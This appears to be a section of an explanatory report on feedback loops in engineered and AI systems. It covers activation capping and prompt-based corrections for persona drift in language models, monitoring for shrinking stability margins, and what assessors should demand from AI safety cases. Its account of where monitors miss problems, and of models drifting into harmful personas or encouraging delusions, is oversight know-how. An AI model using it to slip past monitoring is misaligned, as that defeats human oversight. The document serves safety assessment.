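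The handover can itself start an oscillation. The National Research Council warns that mode changes, especially after failures, can produce sudden movements that trigger one. If the guard returns control as soon as the deviation shrinks, a faulty learned controller may increase it again, so that control passes back and forth indefinitely. It is safer to leave the backup in control until someone has found the fault.

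A second controller that another team developed independently can also help. However, Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is very hard to establish how much safety this adds, because both controllers may fail on the same input.

### Why the remedy needs a closed-loop test

A remedy changes the loop it is meant to control. Suppose each pass multiplies a deviation by 1.05, and engineers add a corrector that subtracts 80% of the deviation it measures. If the measurement is current, the loop gain falls to 0.25 and the deviation almost disappears within a few passes. If the measurement is two passes old, the deviation oscillates, and each swing is about 1.5 times the size of the last. A bench test of the corrector would not reveal this difference, because the corrector calculates the 80% correctly in both cases.

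Remedies can also add new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an electronics bay, which engineers must then analyze for its own failure. In the process they describe, engineers repeat the hazard analysis after each addition until no new hazards appear. The National Research Council similarly wants engineers to reassess an aircraft after every change to its control system.

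### Limiting drift in language models

To limit persona drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. The method puts a floor under the model's position on their scale from the assistant to other characters:

h(new) = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is the list of numbers the model computes internally at a given layer, v is the direction of the scale, h·v is the model's position on it and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the method moves the model up by 2. If the position is 7, nothing changes. The researchers applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

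Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. The lowest rate of harmful answers measured without capping was 65%, and a 60% cut from that would still leave 26%. Capping caused no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones. They did not test reasoning models or the most capable models of the time.

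In long conversations, capped models stopped encouraging delusions and treated suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. But the researchers replayed the user's original messages, so the test was open-loop and can't show how a user would have reacted to the more cautious replies.

Capping also requires access to the model's internal numbers. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested corrections that need only text. Four language models played students with ADHD symptoms in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without correction, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

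The researchers compared corrections made after messages 8, 16 and 24 with corrections made only when the score had moved by about 4.3 points. Each correction either repeated the full description of the student or gave a short reminder to stay in character. In a fifth condition, another model compared the current symptoms with the earlier ones and wrote a specific instruction.

| Correction | Typical number per conversation | Reduction in the rate of drift after message 8 | Final score |
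|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 7.6 |
| Reminder, fixed times | 3 | 22% | 10.9 |
| Reminder, after drift | 5 | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full description, fixed times | 3 | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full description, after drift | 4 | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 3 | 87% | 18.9 |

Correcting only after drift was detected showed no consistent advantage over correcting on a fixed schedule, and it did not reduce the number of corrections. The corrections may have come too late, because a deviation had to build up first. Monitoring was more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it.

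The 87% figure overstates the benefit over the whole conversation because it excludes the decline before message 8, when no correction had yet taken effect. Over the whole conversation, the score typically fell by 6.9 points with specific instructions, compared with 21.0 without correction. The instructions also targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so the student may have scored better without becoming more realistic overall. Because the method used the student's behaviour in the first four messages as its target, it would preserve any mistake in those messages.

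Each correction affected only the next reply. With fixed corrections, scores fell by about 5 points over four-message stretches without a correction and changed by less than 1 point over stretches with one. The corrections seem to have reduced the deviation without lowering the loop gain, so an operator would have to keep making them. Leins and colleagues did not measure the total computation used or whether the conversations still sounded natural.

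### Correcting a network controller while it runs

Hè and colleagues used the worst cases they had found to protect the three network controllers. They compared each controller's decisions with those of the conventional method that did best under the same conditions, and turned the differences into simple rules. For example, one of Park's rules applies when a small job arrives while a slow server has a backlog and a fast one has room, and another makes the fast server available. For Sage, a rule can raise or lower the sending rate by a small fixed step. If no rule applies, the controller acts as usual.

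The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of the worst-case performance gap. The researchers then searched again, against the protected controllers, and wrote new rules for the failures they found. After three rounds, the gap the search could find for Sage had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%. Because this tests the remedy in closed loop, it is stronger evidence than replaying the original failures.

The rules slightly improved all three controllers in ordinary traffic. Retraining the controllers on the difficult cases often worsened their performance in ordinary traffic, and in Sage's worst result, its gap there grew 15-fold. The rules also increased computing time. Sage's total rose from about 4.1 milliseconds per decision to between 4.8 and 5.0, within its 10-millisecond limit.

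Sage's score did not include fairness between data streams that share a link, so it could miss another feedback loop. If many computers used the rules and each sent faster after losing data, they might congest the link and lose more data. An operator should therefore test several protected controllers together.

### Monitoring for a shrinking margin

Operators can rarely push a system in service just to measure its recovery, but ordinary disturbances push it all the time. In a simple loop,

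x(next) = g × x + noise

where x is the deviation and g is the loop gain. If the noise has a variance of 1, the variance V of the deviation settles where V = g²V + 1, so

V = 1/(1 − g²)

| Loop gain (g) | Variance | Passes for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 |

A rising variance can therefore be an early sign that the margin is shrinking, before any limit is broken, but it can also mean that the disturbances have grown. At a gain of 0.5, noise twice as large also gives a variance of 5.3. To tell the two causes apart, the operator can measure the correlation between each reading and the next, which equals g in this loop however large the noise is.

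Estimating the loop gain accurately takes a long record of readings. At a gain of 0.9, the estimate is typically off by about 0.04 with 100 readings and 0.014 with 1,000, so 100 readings can't reliably distinguish a gain of 0.9 from 0.95.

The warning works when the margin shrinks slowly compared with the time the loop takes to recover. If the gain climbs steadily from 0.9 to 1 in 20 passes, the variance has reached only about 13 when the loop becomes unstable, and 20 readings are too few to measure it well.

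A single large kick can carry the broomstick past its point of no return without warning. Neither the decay rate nor the variance shows that a steady push is bringing that point closer, so the operator should also monitor how much of the controller's strength is in use. A sudden jump in gain, like the YF-22's when its landing gear came up, also comes without warning.

The variance can also be steady when the loop has settled at a harmful level, as the database agent's memory could. For such systems, the operator needs to check the level itself, for instance by regularly verifying a random sample of memories. For chatbots, Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's position on their scale during use.

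The alarm threshold has to allow for the number of checks. If a reading follows a bell curve and triggers an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations from its average, independent checks once a minute will produce almost four false alarms a day. A threshold of four standard deviations reduces this to about one every 11 days but detects real problems later.

### What an assessor should ask for

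A safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to provide separate judgments of how safe the system is and how confident the assessor can be in that answer. They also want its writers to record each serious doubt, then either refute it or openly accept the remaining risk. In 2024, they found that most safety frameworks for advanced AI relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

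In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for the most capable AI models, saying that these cases focus on the moment of release. In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. Continuing the case after release matters particularly for systems with feedback, because some loops, such as those through users' habits or future training data, close fully only then.

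Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt's argument that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, though they accept that one written only to confirm a decision is worthless.

An assessor can guard against such paperwork by asking for specific items. The table uses the agent that pays a company's suppliers as its example, and the figures are invented.

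| Item | A useful answer | An answer to send back |
|---|---|---|
| Loop inventory | "The agent rereads its notes on a supplier at the next invoice, about a month later." | "The agent has a memory." |
| Measured margins | "Each wrong note causes 0.3 to 0.5 further wrong notes." | "The agent corrected the error we planted." |
| Allowed input set | "Any text of up to ten pages, from any sender." | "Realistic invoices." |
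| Run lengths | "Each run covers 12 months of invoices without clearing the notes." | "We tested 50,000 separate invoices." |
| Closed-loop results | "With every safeguard on, 3 of 200 runs paid a wrong account." | "The agent handled 99.9% of recorded invoices correctly." |
| Monitor thresholds | "Payments pause if 2% of notes conflict with the supplier register. This caught 46 of 50 planted faults and gave one false alarm a month." | "Staff watch a dashboard." |
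| Stopping rule | "One payment to a wrong account stops the agent until an engineer has found the cause." | "We review serious incidents." |

Useful answers are specific enough for an assessor to challenge. For example, if the answer is three failures in 200 runs, the assessor can judge whether that is too many.

Testing also needs a stopping rule, which the developer should write down before the first run. Suppose a system fails on average once in 1,000 trials, and the developer wants 3,000 trials without a failure. Each attempt has only a 5% chance of success. But if the developer restarts the count after every failure, without changing the system, the chance of succeeding within 14 attempts is more than half. The assessor should therefore ask for the results of every attempt, including those the developer abandoned.
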